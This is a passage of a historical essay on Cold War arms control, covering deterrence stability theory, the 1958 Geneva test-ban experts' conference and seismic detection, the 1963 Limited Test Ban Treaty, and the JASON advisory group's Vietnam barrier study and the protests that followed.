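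The model assumes that each country behaves like one person with settled preferences and only two choices, when a real government could also put its forces on alert, disperse them or call the other side. It also assumes that no officer acts without orders. The value of peace stays at 10, although waiting in a crisis may mean a humiliating retreat. If that lowers the value of peace to −30, the threshold with exposed forces falls from 55% to 29%. With survivable forces it falls only to 86%, which is a good argument for having them. But the model can't show how large *p* ever was, and neither could RAND's calculations. The historian Benjamin Wilson has since criticised the whole theory of stability.

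### Earlier versions

Some of these ideas were ten years old. In 1949 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb project, appealed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for "a truce not a peace". Arms controllers later wanted a similar arrangement between enemies who expected to stay enemies. *The emergence of cooperation* cites several other forerunners from the same magazine. David Inglis and Donald Flanders proposed "A Deal Before Midnight" in 1951, and in 1954 Inglis wanted to ban the hydrogen bomb and favour defence. The May 1956 issue carried three articles on the nuclear stalemate and what might follow it, including Warren Amster's "Design for Deterrence" and C. W. Sherwin's "Securing Peace Through Military Technology".

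Between 1958 and 1961, scattered arguments about arms control became a subject, with meetings, a vocabulary and books that a newcomer could read. This took more than a few people and a single summer.

### Cambridge in 1960

After the conference, groups around Boston began meeting to discuss arms limitation, and a joint seminar of Harvard and MIT faculty became the best known of them. Wiesner wrote in his foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that the groups found very little to read. He concluded that hardly anyone had done the work, since even the classified literature had little on how to limit arms. He did not blame secrecy, because secret information about weapons leaked into the newspapers all the time.

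The *Daedalus* issue was an attempt to fill the gap. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, thought he could not have put together papers of this quality a year earlier. He formed a guest board of ten, chaired by Wiesner, and nine of them worked at Harvard or MIT. Its members included Henry Kissinger, the lawyer Louis Sohn and the physicist Bernard Feld. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT, edited the issue. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the issue and for a closed conference at the Academy on 20 and 21 May 1960, where most of the contributors discussed their drafts with about forty other people. Those present included Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, who had co-written the bomber-base study, and Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department. Several contributors rewrote their papers substantially afterwards.

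Although the money was private, nearly all the authors had worked closely with the military or political side of the government during the 1950s, according to Wiesner. Holton had deliberately chosen them to represent American points of view, because no treaty could succeed without the Senate. That was sensible if the aim was to persuade Washington, but it meant that the theory of how both sides would behave was written from the American side, and foreign readers had to wait for the following issue to comment.

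Schelling's contribution is probably the clearest short account of the new approach. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal reprinted in 2005, lists interests that Americans and Russians shared while remaining enemies. Both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage. Both wanted to avoid false alarms and being dragged into a war by a third country. They might also save money by not buying weapons that cancelled each other out. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other might even make agreement harder. He pointed to ancient despots who hated one another but kept the peace by exchanging hostages.

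He suggested asking which inventions both sides wished had never been made, and then how to undo their effects by agreement. If radar could not reach far enough over the horizon, each country could let the other build an observation post on its land. If it was dangerous for either side to be confident of destroying a missile in an underground silo, a ban on testing large weapons would keep both unsure whether they could.

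Fewer weapons were therefore not always better. A safe arrangement might need more missiles of one kind and cost more than the arms race did. Schelling saw a use for "inhumane" weapons that could destroy a city but not a missile silo, because neither side would be tempted to use them first.

He was frank about the weaknesses of this approach. A reconnaissance satellite might give warning of an attack or help the attacker to find targets, and experts would disagree about which mattered more. By the time diplomats had settled the details, someone might have shown that the reason for the agreement was wrong. The more narrowly an agreement was drawn, the more likely it was to favour one side. Schelling therefore put some hope in restraint without a treaty. The two countries had both stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 with nothing signed, and each presumably held back because the other did.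 (Both were testing again by the end of 1961.)

### The books of 1961

The Academy also organised a summer study on arms control in 1960. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the discussions in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Brennan's list of participants contains only two women, and Krepon says the rest were white men. One of the youngest participants was Morton Halperin, who had been studying nuclear strategy at Yale when Schelling gave a talk there and recruited him to Harvard. Halperin kept telling Schelling that the subject needed a primer, and Schelling eventually agreed to write one with him.

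Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes. They named no final goal beyond these, such as a world without weapons. They thought arms control and military strategy should have largely the same aims.

The three aims can conflict. Submarines make war less likely but are expensive. Accurate missiles might spare cities in a war, but they threaten the other side's missiles and so make a first strike more tempting. Schelling generally put preventing war first in his reasoning, and later arms controllers mostly did the same.

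Brennan turned the *Daedalus* issue into a larger book, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. The publisher printed 20,000 copies, sold them all and printed more, which Adler's notes call unprecedented for such a specialised work. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* says that President Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" on the subject. The Academy published the issue, so it has reason to repeat the compliment. The compliment also doesn't show that Kennedy acted on the issue's ideas.

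In Britain, Hedley Bull published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. Bull was an Australian who taught international relations in London, and his book came out of discussions at the Institute for Strategic Studies, which the Ford Foundation had helped to set up in 1958. He was as doubtful about general disarmament as Schelling, but he came to the subject from diplomacy and history instead of game theory. The two groups reached similar conclusions by different methods, although they also read each other's work and met.

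The books agreed that deterrence would last for a long time, that both sides' retaliatory forces should be safe, that enemies could cooperate without being friends, and that a limited agreement could be worth having even if nothing followed it. They agreed less about where arms control should lead. Wiesner wrote about comprehensive systems of arms limitation and hoped for a lasting peace within his lifetime. Brennan warned readers that his opening essay did not represent a consensus.

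### Disarmers and the case for superiority

Officially, both governments still wanted general and complete disarmament. But Arms Control Wonk points out that each proposed plans with the steps in an order the other was sure to reject. Arms controllers could therefore easily dismiss the idea as propaganda.

The disarmers' better argument was that survivable forces make war less likely in any given year but leave the weapons in place. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is about 39%. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack conceded part of this in 1958, in a document that LeMay and others signed. It wrote that only extensive disarmament, including the abolition of nuclear weapons, could prevent a massive attack, and that everything else would only reduce the danger.

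*Daedalus* gave some space to disarmers, including the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament, in which one country gives up weapons without waiting for the other. In the same issue, Brennan distinguished physical survival from the survival of a country's political system and standard of living. He acknowledged that some people thought complete disarmament and non-resistance might save lives, but doubted that it would save the other two. Abolition by both sides would require nearly perfect inspection, because twenty weapons secretly kept by one country would matter far more than they would among thousands. Arms controllers thought that an agreement that left large forces in place could survive some cheating.

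Other strategists thought that the United States should stay ahead. Bernard Brodie's old opponent William Borden had thought in 1946 that a country could win a nuclear war, and by 1960 this school had a new argument about Europe. The United States had promised to defend its allies, by using nuclear weapons first if necessary, against a Soviet army it believed was much larger than theirs. If both sides' nuclear forces were perfectly safe, the Soviets might not believe this threat and might feel free to fight a conventional war. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) for shelters and for forces that could reduce the damage to the United States, so that the threat would remain credible.

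In the worked example, Kahn's programme would improve the American result of striking first, perhaps from −90 to −50. Schelling would object that this lowers the threshold for war. Kahn partly wanted a lower threshold, because an enemy that believes you might strike will be more careful about invading your allies. Who was right depends on whether Soviet leaders were more likely to start a war out of fear or ambition, and in 1960 neither man had much evidence about that.

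Superiority also had to last, but Wiesner, who had spent about fifteen years helping to build American defences, wrote in *Daedalus* that the Soviets had matched every advance. He thought both countries were so technically capable that each was really in an arms race with itself.

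## Eisenhower's scientists and the test ban, 1957–1963

The agreements Schelling imagined were hard to draft, because the two governments first had to agree on what made a force dangerous. A ban on nuclear tests was simpler, because a country either explodes a weapon or it doesn't. Each side could accept a ban if it was confident of catching the other cheating. Between 1957 and 1963, much of the argument in Washington was about whether cheating could be reliably detected, and physicists argued on both sides.

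The public raised the idea of a test ban first. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with a yield equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Radioactive fallout reached Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries. According to *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018), Eisenhower was not instinctively drawn to a test ban, but protest at home and abroad led his administration to give it priority in arms talks.

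The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American bombs, opposed a stand-alone test ban. Most of the scientists Eisenhower heard from worked for one or the other. In June 1957 Edward Teller and two colleagues from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California told him about the neutron bomb, a proposed weapon that would kill with radiation and cause little blast or fallout. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) compares Eisenhower's remarks to reporters a week apart, before and after that meeting. His support for a ban was more guarded the second time.

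### A second opinion

Sputnik led Eisenhower to seek advice from other scientists. On 7 November 1957, four days after the Soviet Union put a dog into orbit, he announced on television that James Killian would be his science adviser. A committee of outside scientists had existed since 1951, but it could reach the president only through the head of another office. In December it moved into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Killian chaired it, and eleven of its eighteen members were physicists. Eisenhower made these changes to restore confidence in American science, not to pursue a test ban.

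The committee's chance came at a National Security Council meeting in early January 1958. When Dulles complained that American tests were losing the country support abroad, Killian, attending as a guest, offered a study. He gave it to a panel under Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb. Bethe had urged the government in 1950 to promise never to use hydrogen bombs first, so he was not neutral. But everyone on his panel worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting tests, so opponents could not easily dismiss them as peace campaigners.

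Most of the panel at first doubted that a ban would help the United States. They changed their minds because the United States had the more sophisticated weapons, and further tests by both sides would help the Soviets catch up. The panel also thought a ban could be policed. In April the full committee advised Eisenhower to finish the tests planned for that summer and then accept the risk of stopping. Eisenhower now had a technical argument that a ban would preserve an American lead, whereas officials had previously told him it would weaken American defences.

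The conference that followed was partly an accident. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower called this a "gimmick", but he needed a reply. Dulles suggested that experts from both sides discuss how to monitor a ban, though he thought the Soviets very unlikely to accept. The State Department repeated the offer on 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, which left the Americans less than eight weeks to prepare.

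### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air is hard to hide because it sends out a pressure wave and a pulse of radio energy, and the wind carries its debris across borders. If the bomb is deep underground, the debris stays in the rock and only the shaking can be detected from far away. That shaking can be hard to tell apart from the thousands of earthquakes that happen every year.

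In 1958 Western scientists trusted one way of telling explosions from earthquakes, called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismograph should record a push first. In an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. A clear pull at any station rules out an explosion, but pushes at every station don't prove there was an explosion, because the stations may all lie on the same side of an earthquake.

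First motion is also faint, and background noise can hide it. The Western scientists wanted a clear signal from each event at five or more stations, so the stations had to be fairly close together. If doubt remained, inspectors would have to visit the site to look for fresh tunnels, mine shafts and abandoned instruments, and they might need to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

All of this rested on a single underground explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Bethe's panel could consult seismologists, but neither it nor the President's Science Advisory Committee had any as members.

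### What the Conference of Experts agreed

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who sat on Killian's committee, led the Western scientists, and the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet ones. The conference adopted a single technical report. Adler writes in *The emergence of cooperation* that it reached no agreement, but that is true of the Surprise Attack Conference a few months later.

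The hardest bargaining was over the control posts, stations that would monitor for nuclear tests around the world. Their number depended mostly on how small an underground explosion the system had to identify.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By Western estimates, identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 |
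| First Western design | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed report | 160–170 on land, about 10 on ships | Recognises as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion |

Both delegations accepted that this system would probably detect and identify explosions in the air down to one kiloton. They also agreed on the equipment, on about 30 specialists for each post, and on aircraft to collect debris. Any flights over a country's territory would use that country's own planes, with foreign observers aboard. The delegations agreed that an international organisation could send inspectors to the site of an event it could not explain, and they expected between 20 and 100 such events a year at five kilotons or more.

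Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the most important Soviet concession was perhaps accepting the principle of inspection, and that another was allowing 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union. Many of the Americans had arrived believing that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret. Scoville gave up that belief because the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a system sensitive to one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would hardly want.

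The report did not specify how many inspections there would be or who would order them. The Western scientists refused to discuss how many of the staff at each post should be foreign because they considered the question political. The scientists also had no tested method for detecting explosions at very high altitude. Above all, neither government had promised to stop testing.

Fisk had tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the five-kiloton system was an acceptable risk, but nobody would tell him. So a few physicists chose the figures that diplomats used for the next three years. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began on 31 October. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission both thought a ban without other arms control measures would endanger the country.

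### From five kilotons to twenty

The United States hurried to finish its tests before the deadline. The October series, Hardtack II, included seven underground explosions. Their largest seismic waves were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier test had suggested, and at long distances the first motion was weaker still. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the conclusion officials discussed on 30 December, that what the scientists in Geneva had said about five-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about twenty kilotons.

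Killian's committee set out five options. Governments could ban only atmospheric tests, improve the monitoring network, make better use of inspections, permit underground tests below some threshold, or give up on a ban. Any threshold had drawbacks. A 20-kiloton limit would leave little risk of undetected cheating but let both sides go on developing weapons. They could develop much less under a one-kiloton limit, but inspectors could examine only a small fraction of the suspicious events.

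The Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a comprehensive ban, had already proposed in a letter of 23 December to ban atmospheric tests first and leave underground tests for later. It chose atmospheric tests because they caused most of the fallout and were the only kind that governments could readily monitor. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev turned it down. The treaty of 1963 closely resembles the commission's proposal.

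American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviets regarded the 1958 report as settled and took until November to send scientists to discuss it. The two sides then fitted different formulas to the same explosions, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *M* the magnitude on the seismic scale, the American formula was

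*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet one was

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

At 20 kilotons the formulas give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, which matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

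The formulas differed partly because the Soviet scientists threw out readings they considered unreliable, including all those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, while the Americans kept them. Each side accused the other of making the data fit its conclusions. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He also found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to share standards for judging evidence. These scientists used the same textbooks but did not share such standards once a treaty depended on the answer.

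### Explosions in a large hole

The Americans had also brought a new theory, which physicists at RAND had worked out at Teller's suggestion. If a bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, its gases can expand before they press on the rock, so the shock that escapes is weaker. The RAND physicists calculated that this could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

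In Geneva in 1958 Bethe had presented a paper meant to prove that such muffling was impossible. A year later he defended the theory that it could work, alongside Albert Latter of RAND, who opposed a test ban. Bethe deserves credit for helping to make the case against a treaty he wanted. Soviet scientists replied that a large cavity would make almost no difference, or might even strengthen the signal.

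Digging the hole would have been a serious obstacle. An American research project later planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, and expected to spend $3.2 million and almost a year on it. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, a cavity for 300 kilotons would be 3,000 times as large. A government would also have to get rid of the rock without anyone noticing. By September 1965, nobody had tested the theory with a nuclear explosion. The theory was a good reason to distrust promises of perfect detection, but it did not show that large-scale cheating was practical.

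### Teller's case

Teller also opposed a test ban for reasons other than concealment. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and Latter argued that fallout was a small danger and that testing was still needed. Teller and others hoped that more tests would produce "clean" weapons with much less fallout. This mattered to NATO, which planned to make up for its smaller armies with battlefield nuclear weapons that would have contaminated the countries it was defending. Tests might also lead to better defences, and perhaps to explosives that could dig harbours and canals. The Atomic Energy Commission added that the danger to peace came from producing nuclear weapons, which a test ban would not stop.

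Some of these hopes had faded by 1962, when the Kennedy administration thought the neutron bomb was still a long way off and doubted that it would be much use to troops fighting at close quarters. On fallout, the two camps disagreed partly about whether individual risk or total deaths mattered more. The extra risk to any one person was small, as Teller thought, but across billions of people it may add up to a large number of deaths.

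Opponents of the ban had better reason to distrust a moratorium without a treaty. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium at the end of August 1961 and carried out about fifty tests in three months, including the largest ever. Bethe studied the results and concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the moratorium. American laboratories had lost some skills and morale, and the government had prepared so little that it managed only nine underground tests that year. In January 1962 Bethe said that a test ban by itself was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue."

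But the Soviets had not tested in secret. Scoville had predicted in his account of the 1958 conference that they would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught violating one.

### Vela and the number of inspections

Meanwhile the government was paying for the seismology it had lacked in 1958. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the American monitoring network could detect almost every underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear. In March 1961, nearly three years after the Geneva conference, Fisk told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the system still "cannot identify underground explosions" (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*).

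The research programme was called Vela. According to Barth, the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Vela built a station in Oklahoma of the kind the Conference of Experts had recommended, and it detected events more than 2,000 miles away better than expected. Instruments in deep holes were five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface.

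Vela's most useful discovery was that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than the Americans had thought. The earlier estimates came from records for 1932 and 1936. With newer data, the estimated annual number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from about 100 to 40, and the number above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170. Fewer earthquakes meant fewer false alarms to inspect. Some results suggested that tests could be harder to detect. An explosion in loose soil sent out a signal only a fourteenth as strong as one in granite, although it would probably leave a visible crater.

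In August 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States could accept control posts run by each country's own staff under international supervision, but he still wanted inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets had offered three a year in 1960, when the Americans wanted twenty, and had later withdrawn the offer. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three, along with a few sealed automatic stations, an idea that Soviet and American scientists had discussed privately. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two or three would be enough. Dean denied it. The Americans lowered their demand to eight or ten and then, early in 1963, to seven, and neither government moved further.

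An invented example gives some idea of how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that seismographs leave 40 events a year unexplained in the Soviet Union, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one test site is 34% with three inspections, 64% with seven, and 98% with twenty. Inspectors might well find nothing even at the site of a test, but they would also have intelligence to help them choose where to look. Even a 34% risk might have deterred a government that feared exposure.

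The difference between three and seven on-site inspections a year was probably too small to decide whether a ban was safe. The number also had to be politically acceptable. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. By this time, more seismology seems unlikely to have settled the matter.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections. The other banned all but underground tests and needed no inspectors, because each country could detect tests in the atmosphere, and most tests under water and in space, from outside the other's territory. Soviet negotiators rejected both. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty within two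 weeks. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

Barth credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 with moving both sides to make a serious effort. It probably did frighten both leaders into wanting an agreement. But the draft predated the crisis by two months, and the idea behind it predated the crisis by nearly four years. Even after the crisis, the two sides could not settle their dispute about inspections that winter.

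Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. The number of American long-range missiles was growing from 45 at the end of 1961 to 500 two years later, about five times the Soviet total. Jacobson and Stein show that his administration now thought it had enough nuclear weapons and would gain less from testing new ones. He also hoped a treaty would make it harder for other countries, especially China, to get the bomb. Khrushchev had gained a lead in very large weapons from the 1961 tests and wanted to slow an expensive arms race. He had also quarrelled openly with China, whose delegation was in Moscow for bitter talks that same July. The West had been offering an atmospheric ban since 1959, so Khrushchev's change of position needs the most explaining, and American scientists had little to do with it.

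There is a good case that protesters started the process, but Knopf found that protest had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. The treaty looks like an exception, though it's hard to say whether the public's demand or the scientists' advice mattered more, because both led to the same treaty. It banned the tests that produced the fallout, which were also the easiest to detect from a distance. In 1962 these tests had raised radioactivity to its highest level yet, and some scientists worried about iodine in children's milk.

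The experts' clearest contribution was showing which promises each side could check. Bethe's panel also helped separate a test ban from the larger disarmament plans that had blocked it. But their knowledge of underground explosions came too late. Washington had to revise an agreed report within five months, which made the Soviets suspicious and helped opponents of a full ban. If the thirtyfold increase in funding had come in 1955, the diplomats might have started with better numbers, though Khrushchev would still have objected to inspectors.

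Teller asked the Senate to reject the treaty, partly because it would hamper research on missile defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. In December 1958 Killian's committee had warned that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would probably have little effect on weapons development in the long run. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

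## JASON, outside scientists with security clearances

Most of the physicists who argued about the test ban had learned about nuclear weapons in the wartime laboratories. By the end of 1958 Hans Bethe was 52 and Edward Teller 50, and the Pentagon had no regular way to interest younger physicists in its problems. After Sputnik, John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, tried to create a full-time organisation for military research. His colleagues were unenthusiastic, according to Physics Today's *The Jasons*, probably because they would have had to leave their universities.

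Many of them were happy to do military work in the summer, though. Since 1948 the government had sometimes gathered a few dozen leading scientists for two or three months to work on one problem. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, began as an idea from one of these summer studies, according to Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*. Other physicists spent their summers consulting for defence contractors. Many of them more than doubled their salaries this way, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), but they were annoyed that the contractors made twice as much from the work as they did. A few physicists at Berkeley planned to bypass the contractors by forming their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated.

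Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner proposed a group that professors could join without giving up their jobs. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that worked for the Pentagon, agreed to run it, and about 20 physicists, mostly theorists, held the first meeting in January 1960. Goldberger's wife Mildred named the group JASON, after the Greek hero. Its senior advisers at the start included Bethe and Teller, who were on opposite sides of the test ban dispute. The physicists organised themselves before any official asked them to, although Sputnik had already made the Pentagon eager to pay for advice.

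### Members who choose members

The journalist Ann Finkbeiner, who has written a history of JASON, describes the group in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) as having 30 to 40 members, mostly professors, all with top-secret clearances. They meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have paid them.

During the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set aside money for JASON each year. Officials briefed the members on current problems, and the members chose which ones to study. In the first decade they mostly studied missile defence and test bans. This work included the questions that had divided the scientists in Geneva, such as whether a cave could muffle an explosion. By 2011 between five and ten agencies were bringing questions to JASON. It accepts only questions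 that its members can answer with equations and scientific argument, and it doesn't advise on policy.

The government pays for JASON, but JASON's own managers choose its members, who can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become JASON's head in 2011, had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. On most official boards, the government appoints the members. Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, reports that the secretary of the Air Force nominated all 14 new members of that service's board in July 2026, some of them from defence companies.

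JASON's members serve for many years, so they can remember what earlier officials tried and why it failed. But they also choose their own colleagues, and may choose people like themselves. JASON began to admit scientists from other fields only after some acrimony in the 1970s, and in 2011 just 10% of its members were women.

Around 2002 DARPA told JASON to accept three people as members, and JASON replied that the three did not meet its standards. DARPA, which supplied nearly half the group's budget, then ended its contract. The Nautilus Institute dates this to March of that year. In June the office directly above DARPA gave JASON a new contract. JASON had kept the right to choose its members, but it needed a more senior official who was willing to pay.

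### Vietnam, 1966

By early 1966 several JASON members were troubled by the American bombing of North Vietnam, which seemed endless and ineffective. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, helped them ask Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, whether he would welcome a study. Seymour Deitchman, an engineer who worked with them that summer, described the study nearly forty years later in *An Insider's Account*. He remembered the members splitting the work into three questions: whether the bombing was working, whether a barrier could stop men and supplies from reaching South Vietnam, and whether nuclear weapons could close the mountain passes on the route.

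On the first question, they concluded that the bombing had killed a great many people but done little to reduce traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that ran south through Laos. In a short additional paper, Deitchman argued that the United States could not win by wearing down the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong, because they started most of the fighting and could therefore keep their losses in line with their recruitment. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior aides, complained that the data were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy, and he seemed to regard this as a failure of the study.

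The barrier was only partly JASON's idea. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested one to McNaughton in January 1966. In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966) worked out how to build one within about a year from equipment that was nearly ready. They interviewed service chiefs, intelligence analysts, the ambassador to Laos and a geologist who had spent months studying aerial photographs. The answers often conflicted. Some said the trucks drove with their lights on and others said they didn't, and estimates of the supplies moving by road ranged from 30 to 300 tons a day.

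They did learn how inefficient the existing air attacks were. In 1966, American aircraft were flying about 5,000 sorties a month over southern Laos, and they destroyed 421 trucks in the first quarter. If they flew at that rate all quarter, that is about 36 sorties for each truck destroyed, although they were also attacking bridges, depots and boats.

The design had two parts:

- Against people on foot, aircraft would scatter small mines over the equivalent of a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 wide. Microphones would pick up the explosions when somebody stepped on one, and bombers would attack the spot.
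- Against trucks, aircraft would drop microphones every mile or so along the roads. Patrol planes would listen day and night and direct bombers to any convoy they heard.

Each month the system would use about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 microphones. It would cost around $800 million a year to run, not counting lost aircraft.

Deitchman and colleagues acknowledged that they were setting "a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings on the ground." They thought the North Vietnamese might learn to cope within a few months by sweeping the mines, fooling the microphones or shooting down the patrol planes, so the Americans would have to keep improving the barrier. If it worked, supplies might go by sea or through Cambodia instead. It would also be hard to know whether it was working, because nobody had measured the original traffic properly.

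McNamara liked the idea. Deitchman recalls telling him that it had about a one in twenty chance of success, though he warns that his memory may be wrong. The written study was much less pessimistic. McNamara approved the barrier in September 1966. From late 1967, aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, and other planes relayed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Sensor-Oriented Anti-Infiltration Program Begins*.

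McNamara adopted JASON's proposal for a barrier but did not follow its advice to stop bombing the North. Goldberger later complained that the military had treated the barrier as an addition to the bombing, when JASON had meant it as a substitute. However, the design had always depended on air strikes in Laos, and it gave the Air Force a better way to find targets there.

JASON members later defended the nuclear study more often than any other. Freeman Dyson and three other physicists concluded that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring little military gain and might lead to a wider nuclear war. Deitchman heard no more talk of using them after that summer and thought the study had probably helped, but this is weak evidence of its influence. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's head of research, did not remember any briefing on it. Peter Hayes, who interviewed Deitchman in 2003,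 also pointed out that in February 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for nuclear options to relieve the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh.

### The protests of 1972

Few people outside the government had heard of JASON until 1971, when the *New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the Vietnam War. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes the protests members met when they went to Europe the following summer to lecture on physics. On 13 June Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the barrier, came to the Collège de France to talk about quarks, but the audience asked about JASON. He replied, "I am not free to answer," according to a critics' pamphlet reproduced in Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*. Protesters stopped the lecture. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early because the Stanford physicist Sidney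 Drell refused to discuss JASON. In Trieste protesters and police fought outside a conference for Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday.

Some of the protesters had studied the war themselves. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had set up an unofficial war crimes tribunal in 1966, and it sent physicists and doctors to Vietnam. They examined cluster bombs, which could not break concrete or steel, and concluded that the bombs were meant mainly to kill people.

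In a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond and four other European physicists argued that helping with arms control did not excuse JASON for recommending cluster bombs, and that its influence on American policy was an illusion. Drell dismissed their argument as a demand for "political and moral purification". Dyson thought the letter deserved a reasoned answer, and said he was proud to have advised against nuclear weapons. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter wrote that working with the military is always a dilemma for a scientist devoted to peace, but that JASON's members had done it hoping to prevent nuclear war. Goldberger, who called American involvement in Vietnam "completely immoral", blamed the Pentagon for misusing the barrier.

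The critics were right about the cluster bombs, since the barrier needed 10,000 a month. JASON had looked for sparsely populated places and found that many villages in the area were already deserted. But Deitchman and colleagues put the population at up to 20 people per square mile, so the zone for stopping people on foot could still have held about 15,000 people. Goldberger's defence is also uncomfortable for an adviser, because he could not control what the Pentagon did with the design and could not object in public while the work was secret.

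In December 1972 a group of American radical scientists published JASON members' names, and Harold Lewis, who had led JASON during the barrier study, protested that anonymous callers were threatening members' children. Two of the activists replied that the scale of the killing in Asia justified publishing the names.

### Nuclear testing, 1995

JASON continued to work on test bans long after the war. In 1995 the Clinton administration wanted a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also end the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Some officials wanted an exception for very small explosions, in case old weapons deteriorated. The Energy Department, which maintains the American stockpile, asked JASON whether such tests were necessary.

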